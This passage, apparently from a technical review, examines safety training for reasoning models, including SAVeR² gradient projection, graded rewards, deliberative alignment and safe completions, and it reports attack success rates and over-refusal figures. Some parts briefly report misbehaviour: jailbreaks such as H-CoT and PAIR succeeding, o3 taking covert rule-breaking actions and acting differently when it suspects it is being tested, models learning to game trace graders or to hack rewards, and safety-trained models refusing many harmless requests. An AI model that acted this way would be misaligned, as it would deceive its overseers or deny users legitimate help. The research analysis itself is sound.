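Starting from Safety Internal gave the lowest attack success rate in eight of the nine comparisons, without the extra refusals that came with STAR-1. The H-CoT attack still succeeded 38 to 64 per cent of the time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the method preserves reasoning, but the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 83.3 per cent before any training to 60.0 per cent, a loss of seven problems out of 30. GRPO seems to have caused most of the fall, because the model still scored 80.0 per cent after Safety Internal alone, and GRPO applied to the original model also lowered the score. Accuracy on single attempts at MATH problems fell by only one point, from 85.2 to 84.2 per cent. A loss of variety in the model's answers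 could explain this difference, since it would reduce the benefit of having 16 attempts at each AIME problem. But two other groups measured the original model at 71.1 and 76.7 per cent on AIME, so the starting score of 83.3 may have been high by chance.

The models also became much better at judging answers. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 71.1 to 89.3 on a scale that accounts for both missed unsafe answers and false alarms. But Claude 4 Sonnet supplied both the training explanations and the correct labels for this test, so part of the gain may be agreement with Claude's standards.

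If the starting model is safer, fewer groups should give GRPO a training signal. The original 14-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 41.2 per cent of StrongReject prompts, and the Safety Internal version to 0.6 per cent. If every training prompt carried the same risk, about 2 per cent of groups would be uniform, and so provide no signal, for the original model, compared with 95 per cent for the Safety Internal version. Yet GRPO reduced the success rate of H-CoT from 90 to 62 per cent against the Safety Internal version, and only from 100 to 96 per cent against the original. A model's training before reinforcement learning can therefore matter more than the number of groups that provide a signal.

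## Removing the conflict between safety and reasoning updates

A model can lose some of its reasoning ability even when training is stable. SAVeR², which selects prompts by difficulty, is also designed to prevent this loss. Sun and colleagues train the model on safety and reasoning tasks together, and when a safety update would make reasoning worse, they remove the part of the update that would do so. They describe this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". However, two of the four models in their main results still lost some general ability, and their proof assumes a simpler optimiser than the one they probably used.

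### A formal definition of the safety tax

Let $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ be the average score that a model with parameters $\theta$ achieves on a collection of harmless reasoning tasks. If $\theta_0$ are the parameters before safety training and $\theta$ those after it, the safety tax is

$$\mathcal{T}_r(\theta;\theta_0) = \max\big(\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta),\;0\big).$$

A model whose average falls from 65 to 62 has a tax of 3, and one whose average rises has a tax of 0. Because the definition uses an average, a gain in arithmetic can hide a loss in programming.

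### Four graded rewards

On harmful prompts, GPT-4o gives each response four scores between 0 and 1:

| Reward | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Safety reasoning, $R_{sr}$ | 0.5 if the trace identifies all the main risks; 0.5 if it contains nothing harmful |
| Non-maliciousness, $R_{nm}$ | 0.5 if the answer avoids the risk and follows general safety rules; another 0.5 if it is also useful |
| Consistency, $R_c$ | Up to 0.4 if the answer follows from the trace, 0.3 if it adds no important new information and 0.3 if both take the same stance on safety |
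| Usefulness, $R_u$ | Safe, constructive advice in the answer |

The total is $R_{sr}+\alpha_1R_{nm}+\alpha_2R_c+\alpha_3R_u$, with all three weights set to 1.

A second language model writes notes for the grader on each prompt, listing the risks a good trace should cover and the safe advice an answer could offer. With these notes, the average difference between GPT-4o's scores and human scores fell from 0.158 to 0.101.

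Sun and colleagues say the non-maliciousness reward covers both the trace and the answer, but their printed grading instructions for it include only the answer. With those instructions, a response with harmful text in its trace would mainly lose the 0.5 points for harmless reasoning. A response that names every risk, spells out a dangerous method in its trace and then refuses with good advice could still score about 3.5 of the 4 points. As with other trace rewards, the model may also learn to write a better-looking trace without changing how it decides.

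Reasoning tasks have their own rewards. A program checks mathematics answers and runs code, and a grader model scores other subjects.

### The cost of a safety update

Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ for the gradient of the reasoning loss, which is $-\mathcal{J}_r$. Training moves against both gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_s + \beta g_r),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ the weight on reasoning.

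A small change $\Delta$ in the parameters changes reasoning performance by about $-g_r\cdot\Delta$. Training on reasoning alone would therefore improve it by $\eta\beta\|g_r\|^2$, while the joint update improves it by $\eta\beta\|g_r\|^2+\eta\,g_s\cdot g_r$. The difference is the first-order cost of the safety update:

$$\Delta^{\text{tax}} \approx -\eta\; g_s\cdot g_r.$$

The cost is positive when the inner product $g_s\cdot g_r$ is negative, meaning that the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

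### The projection

To remove this cost, Sun and colleagues replace $g_s$ with the closest vector that does not conflict with $g_r$:

$$\min_{\tilde g_s}\|\tilde g_s-g_s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g_s\cdot g_r\ge 0.$$

Only the part of $g_s$ that lies along $g_r$ affects the inner product, so the smallest correction removes that part and leaves the rest:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

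Take a model with two parameters, a safety gradient of $(1,-2)$ and a reasoning gradient of $(1,1)$. Their inner product is $1-2=-1$ and $\|g_r\|^2=2$, so

$$\tilde g_s = (1,-2)+\tfrac12(1,1) = (1.5,\,-1.5).$$

The inner product of the corrected gradient with $(1,1)$ is zero. The table gives the first-order improvement per unit of learning rate, with $\beta=1$.

| Gradient used for the update | Vector | Reasoning | Safety |
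|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | (1, 1) | +2 | −1 |
| Safety only | (1, −2) | −1 | +5 |
| Both, uncorrected | (2, −1) | +1 | +4 |
| Both, corrected | (2.5, −0.5) | +2 | +3.5 |
| Corrected safety only | (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | +4.5 |

Reasoning improves here even with the uncorrected joint update, but more slowly than it would without safety training. The correction restores the full improvement in reasoning but leaves safety half a point lower. It removes the conflict in only one direction, because the reasoning gradient still reduces safety by a point.

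The paper gives two versions of the final update. The main text adds the reasoning gradient to the corrected safety gradient, as in the fourth row, but the pseudocode uses the corrected safety gradient alone, as in the last row. In the second version, the reasoning tasks would protect the model's existing ability but would not train it further.

### Which tasks the projection protects

The projection protects only average performance on the sampled tasks, so performance on individual tasks can still get worse. Suppose the reasoning gradient $(1,1)$ is the average of $(1,2)$ for an algebra problem and $(1,0)$ for a programming problem. The corrected safety gradient $(1.5,-1.5)$ has an inner product of −1.5 with the algebra gradient and +1.5 with the programming gradient. Safety training still harms algebra, but the gain in programming offsets the loss in the average.

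Another part of SAVeR² can make this worse. When the conflict is severe, the projection removes much of the safety gradient. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues give each candidate reasoning task a conflict score,

$$\phi_i=\max(-g_s\cdot v_i,\;0),$$

where $v_i$ is the gradient for task $i$, and keep only the tasks with the lowest scores. In the example, algebra scores 3 and programming 0. If the trainer keeps only the programming problem, it finds no conflict and leaves the safety gradient at $(1,-2)$. The first-order harm to algebra is then 3, twice as much as with both tasks. The selection preserves the safety signal by dropping the reasoning tasks that most need protection.

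Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) had already used the same projection formula in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* to stop a network forgetting earlier tasks. They noted that protecting the average across earlier tasks takes much less computation than protecting every task separately, but gives a weaker guarantee for each task. Sun and colleagues call their mechanism novel and do not cite this work. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the formula with the roles reversed, to protect a model's safety while a user trains it on something else.

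Two related methods protect a wider set of directions than a single average gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in a subspace associated with general abilities, and applies this to supervised and preference training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do something similar in reinforcement learning. They run general tasks through the original model and record the inputs $K$ to each weight matrix $W$. They then allow only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K=0$, so that

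$$(W+\Delta)K = WK.$$

The matrix therefore gives nearly the same outputs as before for all the recorded inputs. The outputs are not identical because Niu and colleagues also allow changes along directions in which the inputs vary very little. They report almost no drop in performance on seven general benchmarks, but they tested two chat models and no reasoning models.

### What the bound proves

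Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the tax after $T$ steps. If $\ell_t$ is the length of step $t$, which is the learning rate multiplied by the length of $\tilde g_s+\beta g_r$ at that step, then

$$\text{safety tax}\le\frac{L}{2}\big(\ell_1^2+\ell_2^2+\dots+\ell_T^2\big),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the reasoning gradient can change as the parameters move. Each step has a first-order effect on the reasoning loss, which the projection prevents from being harmful, and a second-order effect from the curvature of the loss. The bound adds up the largest possible second-order effects. If the gradients stay about the same size, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the bound.

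The bound allows a tax above zero but gives no numerical limit without a value for $L$. It also treats $g_r$ as the exact gradient of average reasoning performance, whereas the trainer estimates it from a small batch of sampled tasks. A safety update that does no harm on those tasks can still do harm on others, especially if the trainer has chosen the tasks with the least conflict. The proof does not apply to abilities that the reasoning data does not cover.

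### The optimiser

The proof assumes that each step equals the learning rate multiplied by the corrected gradient. According to the paper, the supervised warm-up used AdamW, and the reinforcement learning almost certainly used AdamW or something similar. With plain gradient steps, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and gradients clipped to a length of 1 (a common setting), 160 updates could move the parameters a total distance of at most 0.0008, which is probably too little to change a large model's behaviour.

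AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square. Its step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda\theta,$$

where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and the last term shrinks the parameters slightly. Because $v$ differs between parameters, AdamW changes the direction of the gradient as well as its length.

Suppose AdamW scales the first parameter's step by 0.1 and the second's by 1. The corrected joint gradient $(2.5,-0.5)$ becomes $(0.25,-0.5)$. Its inner product with the reasoning gradient $(1,1)$ is −0.25, so reasoning gets worse even though the projection worked as intended. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *UP-MOPD*, use a similar example to prove that such scaling can turn a harmless gradient into a harmful update. Momentum can do the same because $m$ still contains older gradients that may conflict with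 the current tasks, as *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) explains.

AdamW's steps are also much longer than the proof assumes. AdamW can move every parameter by roughly the learning rate, so with 7 billion parameters a step can have a length of up to about 0.4. A plain gradient step with clipping has a length of at most 0.000005. The second-order terms grow with the square of the step length, so the printed bound does not limit the tax under AdamW.

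How often the optimiser undoes a correction varies between experiments:

- Zhu and colleagues trained a language model to learn from a medical teacher and a general one. On 1.65 per cent of steps, the gradient looked harmless to both abilities but AdamW's update did not. They did not project the gradients in that run.
- In *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026), a guaranteed improvement in a secondary objective survived Adam on 92.3 to 99.8 per cent of steps. With momentum but no adaptive scaling, the guarantee failed on 47 to 73 per cent of steps.
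- Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, found a larger problem. When projection halves the gradient in a protected direction, $\sqrt v$ eventually halves too, and Adam restores much of the step. In a small language model, projection reduced forgetting from 12.6 to 11.0 on their scale. It fell to 9.1 when they used the original gradient to calculate $v$.

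These figures don't apply directly to SAVeR², because it removes the whole conflicting component, whose direction changes at every step. They do show that correcting the gradient is often useful but guarantees little about the final update. *UP-MOPD* instead lets AdamW calculate its update and then corrects the update. In the medical experiment, the average score was 59.13 without correction, 59.00 with corrected gradients and 60.03 with corrected updates. These differences are small, but SAVeR² could also correct the update, and its first-order guarantee would then apply to the actual step.

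### Safety and general ability after training

Sun and colleagues trained DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 671 billion parameters, and retrained the three smaller ones with rival methods. The safety score averages eight results from StrongReject, WildJailbreak, XSTest and Beyond Safe Answer (BSA). BSA uses 2,000 prompts to test whether the reasoning trace recognises the risk and whether the answer is safe. The general score averages AIME 2024, MATH-500, two programming tests and MMLU.

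| Training | Safety, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Safety, 14B | General, 1.5B | General, 7B | General, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.98 | 44.03 | 60.80 | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 |
| STAR-1 | 78.23 | 82.77 | 87.22 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 |
| TARS | 78.16 | 73.04 | 84.43 | 46.04 | 63.49 | 72.58 |
| AlphaAlign | 68.65 | 67.75 | 73.87 | 43.98 | 59.95 | 64.36 |
| PPO | 77.95 | 83.50 | 75.85 | 44.09 | 62.10 | 72.21 |
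| GRPO | 79.16 | 78.65 | 82.07 | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 |
| SAVeR² | 82.66 | 92.80 | 94.28 | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 |

The paper prints 65.80 as the original 14-billion-parameter model's safety score, but the eight results average 60.80.

SAVeR² has the highest safety score at every size and the highest general score of any safety method. Under the paper's definition, the tax on these five tests is 0 for the smallest model and the 14-billion-parameter model, and 0.68 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

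Most of that 0.68-point loss comes from programming. On LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.76 to 33.73 per cent, or from 66 of 166 problems to 56. Each score has a standard error of almost four points, so chance may explain part of the fall. The model also lost 0.15 points on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and 0.38 on ProfBench, which tests professional knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter model's average score did not fall, but its MMLU score fell from 67.65 to 64.55 while its AIME score rose by one problem.

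Sun and colleagues trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 15,000 prompts for 500 steps, using 1,024 Ascend processors. On BSA, the share of traces that recognised the risk rose from 37.98 to 72.99 per cent, and the share of safe answers rose from 94.63 to 98.80 per cent. Training changed the traces much more than the answers, as one would expect from these rewards. The MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. If the test used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, that drop is too large to be chance. MMLU is the only test of general ability reported for this model, so the effect on its mathematics and programming is unknown.

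These results support the claim that the tax is small for the models and tests in the study, but not that SAVeR² eliminates it.

### How much the projection contributes

Each ablation removes one part of SAVeR² from the 7-billion-parameter model. All figures are percentages, and the BSA column combines the scores for traces and answers.

| Version | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | BSA | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
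|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.57 | 98.40 | 78.01 | 93.06 | 33.73 |
| No safety-reasoning reward | 93.72 | 89.60 | 52.13 | 92.20 | 34.94 |
| No non-maliciousness reward | 78.17 | 66.40 | 46.07 | 90.60 | 34.34 |
| No consistency reward | 92.76 | 93.20 | 47.85 | 91.80 | 30.13 |
| No reasoning tasks | 98.29 | 99.20 | 61.92 | 90.60 | 30.13 |
| No projection | 98.93 | 97.20 | 68.66 | 90.60 | 32.53 |

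The non-maliciousness reward matters most for safe answers. Removing any of the three tested rewards also lowers the BSA score by at least 25 points, so the graded rewards seem to improve the traces. No test removed the usefulness reward.

The evidence for the projection is weaker. The original model solved 66 LiveCodeBench problems, the version without projection 54 and the full method 56, so the projection recovered at most two of the twelve lost problems. Removing the safety-reasoning reward, which is unrelated to programming, also changed the score by two problems, in the other direction. On MATH-500, the version with projection scored 2.46 points higher, or about 12 problems, which is more encouraging but comes from one training run per version. Including reasoning tasks in training seems to help programming more than the projection does, adding six problems.

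### Refusals of harmless requests

The 7-billion-parameter model in the main results often refuses harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, taken from XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Average false refusals (%) | Average safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.67 | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 2.00 | 59.32 |
| STAR-1 | 35.00 | 94.26 |
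| SAVeR² without harmless training prompts | 47.67 | 98.99 |
| SAVeR² with harmless training prompts | 22.33 | 96.05 |

The safety column averages the StrongReject and WildJailbreak scores. The scores of the version without harmless prompts match those in the main comparison, so the model with the safety average of 92.80 also refused almost half of these harmless requests. The paper gives no mathematics or programming scores for the version with harmless prompts.

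The harmless training prompts come from FalseReject, which also supplied one of the tests. Training on them reduced refusals on that test from 65 to 39 per cent, and on XSTest from 42 to 10 per cent. The resulting model is safer than the STAR-1 version and refuses less often, but it still refuses nearly five times as often as the original.

The reward for harmless prompts may limit the improvement. The printed grading instructions give 0.2 points for each of five criteria, two of which concern separating out the risky parts of a request and explaining why the model cannot address them. A direct, correct answer to a harmless question could miss both, which would encourage unnecessary warnings.

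### What the reruns of rival methods show

Sun and colleagues usefully compare plain GRPO with supervised training on STAR-1, since they have little reason to favour either. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the general score fell from 65.50 before training to 61.75 with GRPO and 61.46 with STAR-1. STAR-1 had the higher safety score, 82.77 against 78.65. Jia and colleagues, by contrast, found reinforcement learning with REINFORCE++ safer than STAR-1 and at least as good at reasoning on average.

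STAR-1's lead over GRPO comes entirely from two of the eight safety results. Both are among the three from BSA, and they depend on how well the trace recognises risks. Without them, GRPO averages 94.2 and STAR-1 93.8. STAR-1 trains the model to copy traces that analyse the request, while the GRPO reward was a single judgement of whether the response was safe. GRPO's weakness on these two results may therefore come from its reward rather than from reinforcement learning.

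The tie in general ability also does not hold at other model sizes. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.86 points with GRPO and 4.65 with STAR-1. Averaged over the three models, the losses were 2.1 points with GRPO and 3.7 with STAR-1. Reinforcement learning seems to have preserved somewhat more ability, but it did not by itself prevent a loss.

Zhang and colleagues claim that AlphaAlign maintains or improves general ability, but in the rerun it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's general score by nine points. Unlike the chat models in the original tests, a DeepSeek model already has its own reasoning format, and combining it with AlphaAlign's may have caused the drop. The rerun does not refute the original results, but it is a reason for caution about using AlphaAlign unchanged on reasoning models.

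Rerunning rival methods on the same starting models and tests removes many of the differences between separate studies, but it cannot show how well each rival would do with settings chosen by its own developers. SAVeR² also adds a warm-up, four rewards and prompt selection as well as the projection, so comparing it with the plain GRPO runs does not isolate the projection's effect. A better test of whether the projection reduces the tax would change only the projection, repeat the run with several random seeds and include harmless prompts in the training data.

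## Safety training by reward in deployed models

Most of the academic experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Companies that sell reasoning models also use rewards to make them safer. Much of the academic work builds on deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI published in December 2024. Company accounts cover larger models and prompts from real users, but they often leave out important details, and outsiders can't repeat most of the experiments.

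### Deliberative alignment

Earlier methods used a written safety policy only to label examples of good and bad responses, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the company's o-series reasoning models the text of the policy and training them to reason about it before answering. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) credits *Deliberative alignment* as the first work to generate detailed safety reasoning from written rules, and lists TARS among the methods that followed.

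Training begins with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. The supervised stage has three steps:

1. OpenAI puts the policy for the relevant category, such as privacy, in front of each prompt. The model writes a trace that refers to the policy, then an answer.
2. A judge, which is a language model with access to the policy, scores the responses, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
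3. OpenAI removes the policy text and trains the model on the prompt, trace and answer.

The policy no longer appears in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall it. ThinkSafe later did something similar with a short instruction to refuse.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the judge scores the model's answers against the policy without access to the traces. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about a later use of the method, explains that rewarding the trace could teach a model to trick its grader. OpenAI describes the reward in words but gives no formula.

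One published o1 trace shows the intended behaviour. A user encoded a request for help evading the police and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its trace, the model decoded the request, identified the trick, worked through the policy on illicit behaviour and decided to refuse.

OpenAI also tested what each stage contributes. It concluded that the supervised stage gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, which reinforcement learning then refines (paper's introduction, reprinted in *LLMs之o3*).

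In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks from StrongReject better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while doing well on XSTest's harmless prompts. Newer models have replaced all four models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They also don't show how much the safety training contributed, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in both its safety training and its stronger reasoning.

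Some of OpenAI's other tests measured how well models followed its own rules. The *o1 system card* (2024) describes an automatic grader that checks whether responses are unsafe under OpenAI policy and whether the model refuses harmless requests. A model trained on that policy has an advantage in such a test. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, thezvi adds that the jailbreaks tested were essentially designed for models without this training, so attackers might find new ones that exploit the reasoning itself.

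*Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* later applied the method to covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. It reports that the training reduced the rate of these actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent in situations unlike those in training. But the traces often included statements that the model might be under test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so the improvement in ordinary use could be smaller.

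### Tests on open models

OpenAI used traces from its own reasoning model. Academic versions often train a weaker "student" on traces from a stronger "teacher", which changes the method considerably. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students, all ordinary chat models, of 0.5 to 14 billion. The prompts came from the larger collection from which STAR-1 was drawn, and some students were trained further with GRPO after supervised training.

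Larger teachers gave safer responses but did not always produce safer students. Small teachers harmed students' general ability more. After learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the largest student lost 48 to 57 per cent of its score on tests of arithmetic and general knowledge. A loss this large probably has more to do with the teacher's poor reasoning than with the safety policies.

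Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many prompts where a student's single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The students had learned to write safety reasoning, but whether their responses were safe still depended partly on chance.

The unsafe responses were closer to what the student would have written before training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose the safest of the eight responses $r_i$:

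$$r^*=\arg\min_{r_i}\;\cos\big(h_{\text{trained}}(r_i),\,h_{\text{original}}(r_i)\big).$$

$h$ is a model's internal state at the last token of the response. The cosine is higher when the trained and original models' states are more similar, so the rule picks the response that the two models represent most differently. The table shows the average percentage change relative to taking a single response.

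| How the response is chosen | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongReject | GSM8K score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.3 | +2.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Highest certainty | +75.5 | +87.2 | +6.0 | −5.8 |
| Least similar internal state | −31.3 | −35.4 | −7.6 | −11.4 |

Choosing the response the model was most certain about made attacks much more successful, so confidence is a poor guide to safety in these models. The similarity rule reduced attack success by about a third. Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of general ability minimal, although an 11 per cent fall on MMLU seems substantial. The rule also reduced attack success after GRPO, by 35 per cent on WildJailbreak and 48 per cent on StrongReject, so reinforcement learning had not removed the uncertainty.

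They conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. That is plausible, but the similarity alone does not prove it. Safety training mainly teaches a student to write policy reasoning and refusals, so any response without them will look more like the original model's output, whatever caused it. They also did not measure over-refusal, although a rule that favours unfamiliar responses might favour unnecessary refusals.

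Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether long policies are the best thing to teach models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, they compared detailed rules with a short policy illustrated by example cases. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, the reasoning model Deepthought and the ordinary chat model Llama-3, on responses to 500 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for PAIR and for PAP, which disguises requests with persuasive wording.

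| Supervised training | Llama-3, PAIR | Llama-3, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Fixed refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Short policy with cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

The cases worked better than the detailed rules in all four comparisons, though only slightly for Deepthought under PAIR. Fixed refusals gave the best protection in three of the four, but they made the models refuse harmless requests indiscriminately.

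The value of a policy may depend on how well the model can reason about it. When Jin and colleagues put the detailed rules in the prompt without any training, PAIR's success rate fell from 84.0 to 55.8 per cent for Deepthought but rose from 44.4 to 78.3 per cent for Llama-3. These results do not contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models reason far better than either, but they suggest that smaller models may need a simpler policy.

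Jin and colleagues then replaced supervised training with reinforcement learning on the model's own case-based reasoning. The reward depends on whether the model refuses and on the quality of its reasoning trace, which OpenAI's method does not score. They report better safety and less over-refusal, even though the training focused on harmful prompts. Their KL penalty may have helped limit over-refusal.

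### Safe completions

A policy that only decides between answering and refusing works badly for dual-use requests, where the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. They argue that training should be based on what the answer contains rather than on a guess about the user's intent.

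Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response $i$ to a safety prompt earns

$$r_i = h_i\,s_i.$$

The safety score $s_i$ is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h_i$, also between 0 and 1, is high if the answer does what the user asked or serves the user's wider interests, for example by suggesting a safe alternative. Neither score depends on the reasoning trace.

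The scores in this example are invented:

| Response to a dual-use question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete technical instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Safe general explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores gives a curt refusal little reward even though it is perfectly safe, whereas TARS would give it the full reward on a harmful prompt. The model therefore has no incentive to refuse curtly when a more helpful safe answer exists.

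Multiplying the scores also lets helpfulness make up for a minor violation. In the table, the answer with slightly too much detail gets a higher reward than the safe explanation. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. The formula guarantees this only if the safety score falls steeply enough for small violations, and they do not say how steeply it falls.

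OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained with refusals and one with safe completions. The rest of the training was the same. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe completions improved safety for dual-use requests and made little difference for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. In the "illicit" category, however, safety on malicious requests fell slightly.

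Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of the increase comes from the scale, which gives a plain refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, though neither does what the user asked. The scale also applies only to safe responses.

Human ratings provide more independent evidence because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

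| Comparison | Judged safe, refusal training | Judged safe, safe completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different safety training | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In the remaining pairs, reviewers found the responses equally helpful. The first row is better evidence for the method than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those models differ in many other ways. But the two versions in the first row differ in their supervised examples as well as in the reward, so the experiment tests the whole method and not the reward formula alone.

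Safe completions also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. An attack success rate counts all unsafe responses equally, so it would not show this improvement. The experiments did not measure performance in mathematics or programming, so the safety tax cannot be estimated from them.

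### DeepSeek-R1's safety reward

DeepSeek has published more of its reward design. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), safety enters in the second of two reinforcement-learning stages, after a further round of supervised training. The reward for a batch of prompts is

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

The first term comes from automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and programming. For general requests, the middle term combines a format check with the score from one of two reward models, depending on whether the prompt belongs to the helpfulness or the safety dataset. The last term is the share of words in the trace that are in the intended language.

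DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and this model scores only the final answer. It trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and this model scores the reasoning trace and the answer together. DeepSeek therefore rewarded the trace in a major released model, a practice OpenAI deliberately avoided.

The helpfulness model does not score responses to safety prompts, so refusing such a prompt could earn a high score without being helpful. As in TARS, the model being trained has to learn from the other prompts not to refuse everything.

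DeepSeek used preference-based rewards and general prompts only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. This left little time for safety training. If each step used 32 prompts, as in the first stage, those 400 steps used at most 12,800 prompts, including the reasoning tasks.

This may help explain why DeepSeek-R1's traces so often missed the risk in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Another possible cause is the safety labels, since a trace can avoid harmful content without recognising any risk. *DeepSeek-R1* does not distinguish between these explanations.

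The other settings let the model change fairly freely. In the first stage, which shared most settings with the second, the KL coefficient was 0.001 and the latest policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps. The KL penalty therefore limited recent changes but did not tie the model to its original behaviour. The clipping parameter was 10, which let a token's probability rise elevenfold before clipping applied. The usual PPO example uses 0.2. DeepSeek found that lower clipping values held back learning, while higher ones could make training unstable.

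### What the companies disclose about newer models

The 2026 statements are less specific. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The overview does not specify what the new grading rewards or whether the grader reads the trace. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high-risk, so the right response now depends partly on who is asking. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach only as largely the same as in two earlier cards.

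Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that when it trained Claude 4, nearly all its reinforcement-learning tasks for harmlessness were chats in which the model could not use tools. It later added tools to these tasks, although the model did not need them to respond. Anthropic also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, its written statement of how the model should behave. The resulting improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. These details do not cover how Anthropic scores responses.

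Company test results also reflect the combined effects of training and other safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports little over-refusal but somewhat more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than in recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt, the text the company places before each conversation, improved how the model handled harmful requests. Anthropic had earlier dealt with some weaknesses in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a similar way. The finished product's behaviour therefore does not directly measure what reinforcement learning achieved.

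*SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a more direct comparison. The team gave Gemini's usual supervised training to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two groups scored about the same on harmful requests, over-refusal and several other tests of behaviour, including one for reward hacking.

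The team concludes that pre-training and supervised training account for most of Gemini's safety behaviour. This is surprising evidence against the idea that safety training needs rewards, but it concerns only the net effect of reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics or programming could have made the models slightly less safe while safety rewards made them safer. A reader also asked whether the supervised data included outputs from models given safety instructions. If the data came from models trained with rewards, the supervised versions could have picked up some of the effect of those rewards. The team does not extend its conclusion to other companies' models.

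### A comparison of 32 open models

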